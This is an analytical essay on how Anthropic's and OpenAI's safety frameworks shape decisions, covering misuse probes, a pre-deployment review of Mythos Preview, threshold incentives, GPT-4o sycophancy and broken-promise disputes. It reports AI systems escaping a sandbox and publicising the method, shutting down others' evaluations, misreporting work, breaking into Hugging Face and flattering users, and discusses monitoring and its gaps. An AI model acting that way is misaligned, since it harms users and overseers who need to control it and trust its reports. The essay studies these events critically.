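The clearest case of reuse at Anthropic is its filtering methods, which it developed for weapons and later applied to hacking. When Anthropic planned the weapons filters in October 2024, it already wanted a system that was easy to extend. For the slower monitoring after the model has answered, a small, cheap model could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. Engineers could add models or steps as new threats appeared.

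Anthropic deployed the finished filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Eleven months later, its system card for Mythos Preview described two sets of protections. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic had newer filters that covered more relevant content and were harder to get around, with exemptions for approved users. For hacking, it used probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. It described these probes as similar to those in its Constitutional Classifiers work.

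The hacking probes sort activity into three groups:

- Prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, where Anthropic expects almost no innocent purpose.
- High-risk dual use, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw, which some defenders need to do but which could cause significant harm.
- Dual use, such as searching for flaws, which is usually harmless.

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the probes only to monitor users. It did not block anything the probes flagged, because it had already vetted the users and wanted them to be free to do defensive work. For future general releases of models with strong hacking skills, it planned to block the prohibited group and most of the high-risk group. By November 2026, it was holding back such releases until it could improve its misuse classifiers.

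None of the policy's thresholds covers cyber ability, so they did not require the hacking probes. But Anthropic itself compares the probes with its earlier weapons filters. If Karnofsky is right that the policy is the main reason researchers prioritised those filters, the policy probably helped Anthropic monitor hacking too. This is better evidence of spillover than anything in the decision to withhold Mythos Preview.

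The policy probably improved the tool Anthropic used to watch for hacking. Anthropic would surely have done this in some way without the policy, given what the model could do, but its probes might have been cruder or come later. Even its ASL-2 safeguards included automated misuse detection, and its Usage Policy also applied to Mythos Preview. The company's separate framework for legal duties may also have called for monitoring.

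The access scheme changed more in the transfer from biology to hacking. In biology, Anthropic gives the public a filtered model and exempts a few trusted users from the filter. With Mythos Preview, it withheld the model from the public and gave trusted users access without blocking. In both cases, vetting and monitoring compensate for weaker filters, as version 2.2 required for trusted users. But in the hacking case, most of the protection came from denying everyone else access.

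Anthropic also reused some review standards. It gave Mythos Preview the full alignment assessment it would run before a public release, although the limited release had already reduced many of the risks. The system card also includes tests on child safety, self-harm and political bias, but it does not indicate that the weapons filters protect against those harms, so the filters' reuse is documented only for hacking.

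### The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let employees use a new model as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Early versions could then work as agents in the company's coding tools, sometimes with little supervision. Mythos Preview's abilities were improving so quickly that Anthropic first kept it out of those tools for 24 hours and let only a small group test it. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems.

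Staff from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. They replayed a week of employees' requests to coding agents. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys, and it refused. The team also checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. The team found no evidence of consistent harmful goals, though the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Research leaders reviewed the team's recommendation and allowed internal use to begin on 24 February 2026.

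Version 3.0 replaced version 2.2 on the same day, so the review took place around the changeover. Neither version appears to have required the review. The deployment standards in version 2.2 covered people misusing a model, and that version required a report on a model's own harmful goals only if the model passed the threshold for automated research.

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework, which the company described as making only minor changes to 3.0, requires it to publish an analysis of certain internal models within 30 days but does not require tests before employees start using them. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that a model falls under the rule, so the company may have complied even though it published its analysis of Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began.

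Anthropic describes the review as a response to what it saw in training and does not attribute it to the policy. The approval process also suggests that the policy did not prompt the review, since research leaders made the decision and the company does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer. But staff had just finished preparing version 3.0 of the policy, which covered sabotage by AI systems working inside AI companies, so they may have had that danger in mind. The review is best understood as extra caution about a risk that the new policy covered.

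It did not catch the worst problems. In later internal use, early versions of the model took a few dozen significant harmful or unauthorised actions. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a restricted computer and contact a researcher. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. When a researcher told it to end one evaluation, it also shut down everyone else's similar evaluations. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how risky these early versions were when it first let employees use them.

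In a later retrospective, Anthropic found that the review had not tested the model enough in long sessions of independent work, where the most worrying behaviour appeared. Such sessions are hard to imitate convincingly in automated tests. Because only a few testers had access, the model was also tried on fewer kinds of work, and the short deadline encouraged the testers to look for blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and promised to repeat it for future models.

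Anthropic then included the practice in its reporting under the policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the "pre-internal-deployment review process" in its chapter on misaligned models. If that section describes the review as one of Anthropic's current safeguards, the reporting duty now applies to the review. Anthropic could still drop the review, which its policy had not originally required, but it would have to disclose any noteworthy change.

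## How do risk thresholds distort decisions near or outside them?

A company sets a capability threshold so that it will act when its models become dangerous. But if declaring that a model has crossed the threshold would force the company to stop training or selling it, the company has a reason to decide that it hasn't. Thresholds can also mislead people into treating a model as safe because it isn't dangerous enough to trigger the company's rules.

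### Pressure not to declare a crossing

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky gives an insider's account of the pressure at Anthropic to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. He says the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross two higher thresholds within two years, one for helping state weapons programmes and the other for dramatically speeding up AI research. He believed that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed either one would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally, which could have been extremely damaging to the company and brought little visible public benefit.

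Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wished it weren't in that position.

The admission, like the rest of his testimony, is credible, but it also helped his case for the rewrite. His view that the calls were reasonable is harder to check. Careful people can reach opposite conclusions from unclear evidence, so a judgement can be defensible and still be influenced by the downsides of deciding the other way.

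In a toy model of this decision, let p be the probability that an AI system has crossed a threshold, L the loss the company counts if it fails to declare a real crossing, and C the cost of declaring one. L might include harm to the public, lawsuits and lost trust, while C might include a delayed launch and new safeguards. The company declares a crossing when p × L is greater than C.

Suppose p is 0.3 and L is 100, so the expected loss from staying silent is 30. On the same evidence, the company would declare if the loss from declaring were 10 and stay silent if it were 60.

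| Probability of a crossing | Expected loss from silence | If declaring costs 10 | If declaring costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 0.3 | 30 | Declares | Stays silent |
| 0.8 | 80 | Declares | Declares |

The company needs a probability above 10% to declare at the lower cost and above 60% at the higher one. Outside that range, the difference in cost doesn't change the decision, so a model that is obviously harmless or obviously dangerous is treated the same at either cost.

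Real companies don't decide with a formula, and the consequences of declaring that a threshold has been crossed may affect how staff read the evidence. Someone who dreads a pause might find an innocent explanation for a worrying test result and lower their estimate from 30% to 8%. They would then stay silent even if declaring had milder consequences, and could sincerely say that they had followed the evidence.

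The model also fits the contrast between Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 and the pressure Karnofsky describes. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 when it could not rule out danger, and it wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that the burden on its operations had been reasonable. The pressure came at the higher thresholds, where the expected burden was far greater. This doesn't prove that the burden explains the contrast, because the higher thresholds also concerned different abilities.

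### How avoidance can spread to other choices

The pressure becomes spillover only if it spreads from the declaration to choices the framework does not govern. Testing is an obvious place for this to start. In the example where declaring costs 60, a free and perfectly accurate test would seem worth running, because the company would declare only if the model had crossed the threshold. Its expected cost would then be 18 (0.3 × 60), compared with 30 if it stayed silent without testing.

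But people may blame a company less for missing a danger than for hiding one it had found. Suppose the loss from wrongly staying silent is only 40 if the company never ran the test, but still 100 if it ran the test and concealed the result. Staying silent without testing then has an expected loss of 12, compared with 18 if the company runs the test, so the company is better off not testing. If the loss from declaring the danger were only 10, testing would bring the expected loss down to 3, and the company would want to test. Severe consequences for declaring a danger can therefore discourage a company from looking for it as well as from reporting it.

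Frameworks limit this by making some tests compulsory, but a company still has to decide which models the rule covers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers incremental updates if they bring unexpectedly large increases in ability. When OpenAI fine-tunes a model that is below its High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments," Fortune reported. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

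Such a rule is reasonable because OpenAI was releasing models more often, and repeating every test after every small change would be wasteful. But it could also tempt a team to build its next product as a series of small updates instead of one new model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model, so how well the rule works depends partly on whether anyone brings those cases to the group.

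The delay from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold also depends on timing. If a company's new filters will be ready in June, declaring in March means a three-month delay, while declaring in June may mean almost none. The company might therefore schedule its most demanding test for June and use the model internally until then. The same incentive can be useful if it leads the company to finish the filters by March, much as Anthropic planned its weapons safeguards months before it needed them.

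Decisions about who gets access to a model are the hardest to judge from outside. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with High cyber ability needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against its own harmful behaviour before large-scale internal use. A company could put off some of that work by giving the model to only a few employees. But a careful company would also restrict a model that might be dangerous, so only internal records could show whether managers wanted to reduce the risk or avoid the requirement.

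No public evidence shows that a company chose its tests, launch dates or customers to stay below a threshold. Karnofsky's testimony shows that the pressure existed, but not that it spread.

### OpenAI declared a costly crossing anyway

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that companies can resist this pressure. If a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the April 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI nevertheless announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level.

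Declaring this delayed OpenAI's work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) described "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its wider security work. It estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. A significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

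By 1 September, the evidence was much stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that in expert-led tests the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI then declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Denying this would have been hard by then, whatever the consequences. The August announcement is the better counterexample to threshold avoidance, because OpenAI made it while still uncertain.

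However, the announcement may have been a smaller sacrifice than the framework's wording suggests. OpenAI had already stopped some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so it was making part of that sacrifice anyway. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued under stricter controls, and within four weeks the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Staying silent had also become riskier, because another incident after the break-in would have looked far worse if OpenAI had not disclosed its doubts about Astra.

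This was also a single case, and outsiders were bound to hear about it. If another company had similar doubts about a model and kept them private, there would be no announcement to compare with OpenAI's.

### When tests can show neither safety nor danger

The burden of declaring that a model has crossed a threshold matters most when better evidence can't settle whether it has. Anthropic thinks it has been in this position with biological weapons, and calls the problem a "zone of ambiguity".

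Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk from a given model is low. But these results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. A model that passes a written test about pathogens may still be unable to help an amateur make one, which takes practical skill with equipment and living material.

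Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A finding that last year's model was fairly safe may not reveal much about the one now on sale.

Karnofsky adds that more than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, the company had found no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line to separate safe models from dangerous ones. METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies had allowed a company to keep going if reckless rivals did, provided it openly declared its own work unsafe. This exception assumed that the company would know when to make that declaration and that others would find its evidence persuasive.

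When a model has not been shown to be either safe or dangerous, whether a rule applies to it depends on the burden of proof. A rule that requires safeguards unless the company can show that the model is safe covers every such model, while a rule that requires action only after someone has shown danger covers none of them. Anthropic followed the stricter approach with its weapons filters, which it could add without much difficulty. Applying that approach to a pause of several years would have meant stopping on evidence that might never become convincing.

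Anthropic found that its doubts also weakened the case for governments and rivals to act. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused alone amid such doubts would seem to be crying wolf. A company therefore has less to gain from declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, while the pause that follows gives it more to lose.

### Did version 3.0 reduce the distortion?

Anthropic responded to this problem in February 2026 by removing most of the consequences of crossing a threshold. It argued that ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone had together made the old policy unworkable. It considered defining the higher safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

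Karnofsky argues that the change makes honesty easier because a conclusion no longer triggers an excessive penalty. Under the old policy, staff would have constantly had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the standard, whereas a Risk Report only has to describe how much risk there is. He would not have wanted to work on such reports under the old rules.

A reader commented under his post that dropping the commitment to pause solves the problem by giving up the restraint. The reader argued that if fear of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement, the company might not be able to govern itself at all. The reader also expected the conflict between safety and commercial success to grow, and warned that without the commitment, Anthropic would be free to deploy very unsafe models.

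Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. People are often reluctant to admit a mistake, and he doesn't think this shows that an organisation is badly run. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's leaders, but the concern about the assessments remains because a tester can lean towards the convenient answer without being told to.

In the toy model, each side is right about a different case. Suppose that after the rewrite, declaring a crossing no longer brings a pause, so the company's loss from declaring falls from 60 to 5. The company now declares the crossing and carries on, whether the probability of a crossing is 0.3 or 0.8. At 0.3, it used to stay silent and carry on, so the public learns something and loses no protection. At 0.8, it used to declare the crossing and pause, so the public loses the pause, as the critics fear.

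The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. Karnofsky doesn't believe such a policy will make any leading AI company stop on its own for a significant time. GovAI's analysis also describes a pause as unlikely, and notes that the commitment was always conditional because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. If these assessments are right, the rewrite gave up less protection than it seemed to.

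A commitment can discourage a risky release even if nobody is sure the company would keep it. The GovAI researchers concluded that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking it would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report that admits the risk is too high and then justifies deployment. They still came to see the rewrite as better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow in practice.

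thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, raises a more practical objection. A company that has promised to pause must stay able to pause, for example by planning how it would serve customers and pay its bills without a new model. thezvi worries that Anthropic will stop making such preparations and then never seriously consider a pause. He also points out that people can always produce a safety argument that convinces themselves if enough depends on it.

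His last point suggests that some of the distortion has moved into the reports. Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models. GovAI had warned that using the old escape clause would create an incentive to argue that the extra risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy requires extra approvals but leaves some of that incentive in place.

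Events in November 2026 give both sides some support. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, as Karnofsky's argument would predict once declaring this had become less burdensome. But its models had also improved, the definition had changed, and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to hide important facts. That same month, Anthropic was holding back general releases and had postponed its next pretraining run. It still showed some restraint after the old commitment ended, though it could choose differently next time.

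Companies can also change a threshold's consequences as their models approach it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The company had just found that Astra might be at the Critical level, and the framework's April 2025 text had anticipated an update before any model reached that level. OpenAI said its new approach would extend beyond the existing framework, so the rewrite may make the rules stricter. But a company that revises its rules while a particular model awaits release knows how each change will affect that release.

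### What happened with GPT-4o

People can also take a result below the threshold to mean that a model is cleared on harms nobody tested for (the permission effect). A possible example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users excessively.

Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and emotional dependence. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

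OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flattery. It had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

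OpenAI's review before release produced mixed results:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- In a trial that compared versions with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new one.
- OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company normally runs them before a user trial, so the update presumably passed.
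- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but had no test for it in the launch process. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of that process either.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions, despite good test scores and user ratings. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call." The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

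### Did passing the framework's tests play a part?

The timing gives an obvious reason to suspect the framework. Nine days before the rollout began, OpenAI had announced that it would handle persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework, partly through its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec discouraged flattery, but the launch process had no specific test for it, so the Model Spec had less force than the Preparedness Framework, which did not cover flattery.

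Still, OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone released the update because it had passed the framework's tests. The company attributes the decision to users' response. It describes checks for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as a step for "potentially frontier models" and doesn't say whether this update went through them. Under the rules for incremental updates, it may not have needed to, in which case there was no passing result to misread.

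Removing the persuasion category probably wasn't the cause either, because nine days is a short time for a revised policy to change how a company reviews a routine update. The category's Critical level also concerned a model that could talk people into acting against their own interests, and a test for that could easily have missed a model that agreed with people too much.

The framework may also have influenced, less directly, where OpenAI put its effort. The company admitted that its review of general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its review of the severe risks it tracked. Flattery was unlikely to qualify as one of those risks, because gradually making some users more isolated doesn't fit OpenAI's description of sudden or irreversible harm to thousands of people. Yet if flattery seriously harmed only one in every 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, it would harm 5,000 people.

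OpenAI might have neglected flattery even without a framework, because it is hard to measure and users enjoy it. Showing that the framework made things worse would require evidence that staff moved from behavioural testing to work on severe risks, or cited the framework's results when they dismissed the testers' doubts. OpenAI has published no such evidence. The case shows that a model can do well in a company's launch review and still have a serious fault, but it doesn't confirm a permission effect.

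OpenAI's commitments afterward are better evidence of influence, in this case toward more caution. The company promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to experts' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It concluded that no launch was "small".

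The company wrote that it needed to block launches over behaviour "like we do other safety risks." This resembles extension by analogy, because the company was applying an existing kind of veto to a new subject. But those other risks included everyday misuse as well as the severe dangers in the framework, so the idea may not have come from the framework.

The promise may also help explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI was concerned that the model exceeded its authority and described its work poorly, problems similar to the reliability and deception issues it had said would block a launch. It did not publicly connect the two decisions, but the promise is a more specific possible source for its internal standard than the Preparedness Framework.

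### Looking for a second case

The closest possible example from 2026 is a monitoring gap OpenAI disclosed after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the models its staff were using, because it considered these the riskiest activities. It did not monitor all the other training runs and tests in which models could use tools. It later required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

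OpenAI also concluded from later tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it was not using them where the incident happened. The framework's misuse safeguards for High cyber ability apply to external deployment, which may have encouraged staff to think a test environment needed less protection.

This would be a permission effect if staff had relaxed because a model had passed the framework's tests. OpenAI instead says that it had ranked its activities by risk and monitored the riskiest ones. Its framework also covers cyberattacks, so the gap looks more like incomplete protection against a known risk than misplaced confidence about an untested one.

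No documented case from 2026 clearly shows a permission effect. The decisions to withhold Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence against one, but both were prominent models with faults or abilities that were hard to ignore. A permission effect is more likely with a routine update that nobody expects to be dangerous. OpenAI saw its GPT-4o update that way, and thought the change too subtle to announce in advance.

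## What do outsiders take a framework to promise?

Job candidates, journalists and rival companies also read or hear about safety frameworks and form expectations about how a company will behave. When those expectations go beyond the text, people may hold the company to a promise it did not quite make and press it over decisions its framework does not cover.

### When a promise is informative

A company knows how much it cares about safety, but outsiders have to guess. Economists call an action a signal if it helps outsiders guess. A promise works as a signal only if making it would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one. Otherwise both will make it, and outsiders can't use it to tell them apart.

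Suppose that any company gains 10, through easier hiring and a better reputation, by promising to hold back dangerous models. A careful company would hold such models back anyway, so it loses only 2 in flexibility by promising. A careless company wants to sell them, so it would lose 15 in sales if it kept the promise and 12 through public anger if it broke it. Both losses exceed the gain of 10, so the careless company makes no promise, and outsiders can recognise the careful company by its promise.

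Now suppose the careless company can revise the promise before it applies, and loses only 4 by doing so because people are mildly annoyed. It can promise, collect the 10 and revise later, for a net gain of 6, so both companies publish the same promise. If a company can revise its framework at will, outsiders can learn from the framework only to the extent that revising it would hurt the company.

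CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and describes four ways in which a signal can be costly:

- Tying hands: making a public commitment that is embarrassing to abandon, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs: paying at the start, for example by building large test facilities.
- Installment costs: agreeing to keep paying in future, for example through continuing verification.
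- Reducible costs: paying at the start but recovering the money over time, depending on what one does next. CSET's examples include investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) developed the ideas of installment and reducible costs for the study of international relations and tested all four mechanisms in experiments. Each made a signal more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. Anthropic's early work on weapons filters resembles a reducible cost, because the company recovers its investment only if it later uses the filters. But people may judge companies differently from states.

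A framework mostly works by tying the company's hands, but some parts of it are more costly than others.

| Part of a framework | What it costs the company | How informative it is |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a finished model | Sales, and perhaps a lead over rivals | Very, if outsiders can tell the model was ready |
| Publishing its own failures | Embarrassment, especially for a company that fails often | Fairly, though the company chooses what to disclose |
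| Outside review | Control over the verdict | Very, if reviewers see the evidence and can publish criticism |
| Preparing finances for a pause | Money it could have spent on growth | Hardly at all, because outsiders cannot see it |
| Promises about future models | Little until such a model exists | Depends on the cost of revising them |
| Recommendations for the whole industry | Almost nothing | Hardly at all |

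In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could support a pause. Keeping that promise might have been expensive, but few people outside the company could have checked whether it was doing so.

A promise of outside review can demand little or much of a company, depending on when the review must start. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised reviewers full or nearly full access to its Risk Reports, but required review only in circumstances that did not yet apply to its models. Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company feared having to arrange a review when no suitable reviewer was available. A completed review is more informative than a promise of one. In its review, for example, METR published the view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research.

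A costly signal can still be misunderstood. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal's meaning depends on its role in the wider system of information and incentives. A long pause by one company would be about the costliest signal available, yet Karnofsky expects that it would look like a false alarm and help Anthropic's rivals recruit and raise money. He thinks a company's call for a general slowdown is more credible if the company is winning. Anthropic's delays of November 2026 were too short to test his views.

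### What Anthropic wrote and what people heard

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 plainly promised that the company would stop making its models more capable, or hold back new ones, if it could not keep up with the matching safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this promise perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

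The policy also required Anthropic to get the board's approval for any change and to record the change in the document before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test.

Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. In a footnote about how it measured risk, it added that it would not be acceptable for its own models to be dangerous just because other companies' models were.

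The escape clause in version 2, which thezvi quotes, was broader because it covered competition from a less careful rival that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards for this reason, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own systems, and make the case for regulation to the US government. But in version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic still called its promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards a "public commitment".

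Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. This describes version 2 better than the original, whose emergency exception was for situations much more extreme than ordinary competition.

Many people remembered the promise better than the exceptions, and some Anthropic employees seem to have encouraged this. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, says some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect itself against state-backed hackers.

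In another exchange that thezvi quotes, a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger maintained that he had only been saying what the conditions were, not that they would never change. His words can be read that way, but a reader at the time could easily have taken them as reassurance that Anthropic would pause.

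Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks critics took Hubinger's comment out of context, but he accepts much of the general charge. He says that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments seem far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He counts himself among those who acted poorly. He also points out that no version of the policy made clear what a "commitment" was or what would happen if the company broke one. These criticisms are better evidence coming from an employee than they would be from a rival.

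Journalists could also overstate the promise. TIME wrote that Anthropic had committed never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. The 2023 policy required particular protections and tests at each level, which is less than a guarantee.

Some people went further and treated the policy as evidence of Anthropic's general character. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom thezvi quotes, says employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company later did, he says, the policy became the new reason to trust it. But a company can follow if-then safety rules and still build the most capable model in the world.

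When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, it added a footnote explaining that its policy did not require the decision. It may have anticipated a similar misunderstanding, since it had little other reason to include the footnote.

### The charge of broken promises

On 1 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect, thezvi accused the company of breaking promises that people had relied on. He thought this would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He also thanked Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it wanted to release a dangerous model. In his view, the policy now contains only statements of intent, and employees should stop saying the company is "committed" to things.

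Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and supported abandoning it, but he still wanted to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. He argued that employees had benefited hugely from the promise because it made working at Anthropic more acceptable and deflected criticism. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from a demanding promise and later found an easier alternative to keeping it, like the careless company in the example, even if Anthropic's employees were sincere when they made it.

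Karnofsky had expected people to be upset. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he argues that AI changes quickly, so a rigid promise can force a company to do things that no longer help safety, and he asks critics to judge each change on its merits. He also addresses the worry that regulators will take companies less seriously. He thinks that if regulators conclude that companies will not slow down on their own, they will be right.

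Replying to comments on his post, Karnofsky said he was surprised by how few critics could give specifics about who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of it. Habryka's recollections provide some evidence about who promised what. There is much less evidence about decisions people made because of those promises, since people seldom publish their reasons for taking a job or withholding criticism.

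Both sides can find support in the 2023 text. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, and thezvi confirmed that the board approved the new version. But Anthropic had also called the pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect, so removing it is hard to describe as an incremental update. Readers had good reason to expect the pledge to remain, even though Anthropic had never promised to keep it forever.

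Press accounts were generally simpler. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and TIME reported that the company was dropping its policy's central pledge. Semafor described the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure that AI would be safe, but didn't mention the exception for less careful rivals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

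As thezvi points out, public anger was supposed to enforce the commitments. People did get angry, but Anthropic revised its framework anyway, so it evidently considered the backlash bearable.

Anthropic may suffer a lasting loss of trust in its promises. When Thomas said that version 3 committed the company to reporting on some internal models, Habryka objected that the right word was "intending". If many people discount its promises in this way, Anthropic will have to rely more on visible delays and outside reviews to show that it is serious.

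The anger could also lead other companies to write vague frameworks that promise little, to avoid similar criticism. A reader of thezvi's post complained that critics were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than they punished OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the idea of safety.

### How expectations turn into pressure

Outsiders' expectations affect deployment only if people act on them in ways that matter to the company. There is public evidence that job candidates, employees and journalists do so, but it is stronger evidence of what they expect than of any effect on a release.

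Anthropic's policy helped it recruit people who worry about AI risk. Thomas says it "definitely played some role", though he thinks talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. New employees may interpret the policy broadly. For example, someone who joined because she believed Anthropic would hold back any dangerous model might have objected to a general release of Mythos Preview, even though the policy had no threshold for hacking. Nobody has publicly described such an objection, so it is plausible but unproven that hiring extends the policy's influence beyond its stated scope.

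Employees can also influence a company that has no safety framework, but that influence may not last once the company's interests change. Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that after staff protested in 2018 over Project Maven, a US military AI project, Google announced it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It later took on Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, and dismissed employees who protested against it. In 2025 it formally dropped the pledge, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

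The disagreement inside Anthropic over version 3.0 seems to have been milder. Karnofsky reports a fair amount of discussion about whether public goals would motivate the company as strongly as the prospect of delay had. Thomas supported the new version but wrote publicly of feeling "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original. The discussion and Thomas's comment were both about the policy's own terms, so they are evidence that employees cared about the framework, but not that they applied it to other decisions.

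The clearest case of outside pressure came from a journalist on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next set of protections, by the time it reached ASL-3. Opus 4 was its first model with ASL-3 protections, but the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4.

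An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its policy at any time, saying the board had to approve changes. After the article appeared, Anthropic told Obsolete that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this response to the article but noted that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs.

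The article also needed a clarification about how Anthropic had disclosed the change. The company's version history page did not explicitly mention dropping the promise, but a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page discussed it. A reader who checked only the version history page could reasonably have believed that the promise still applied.

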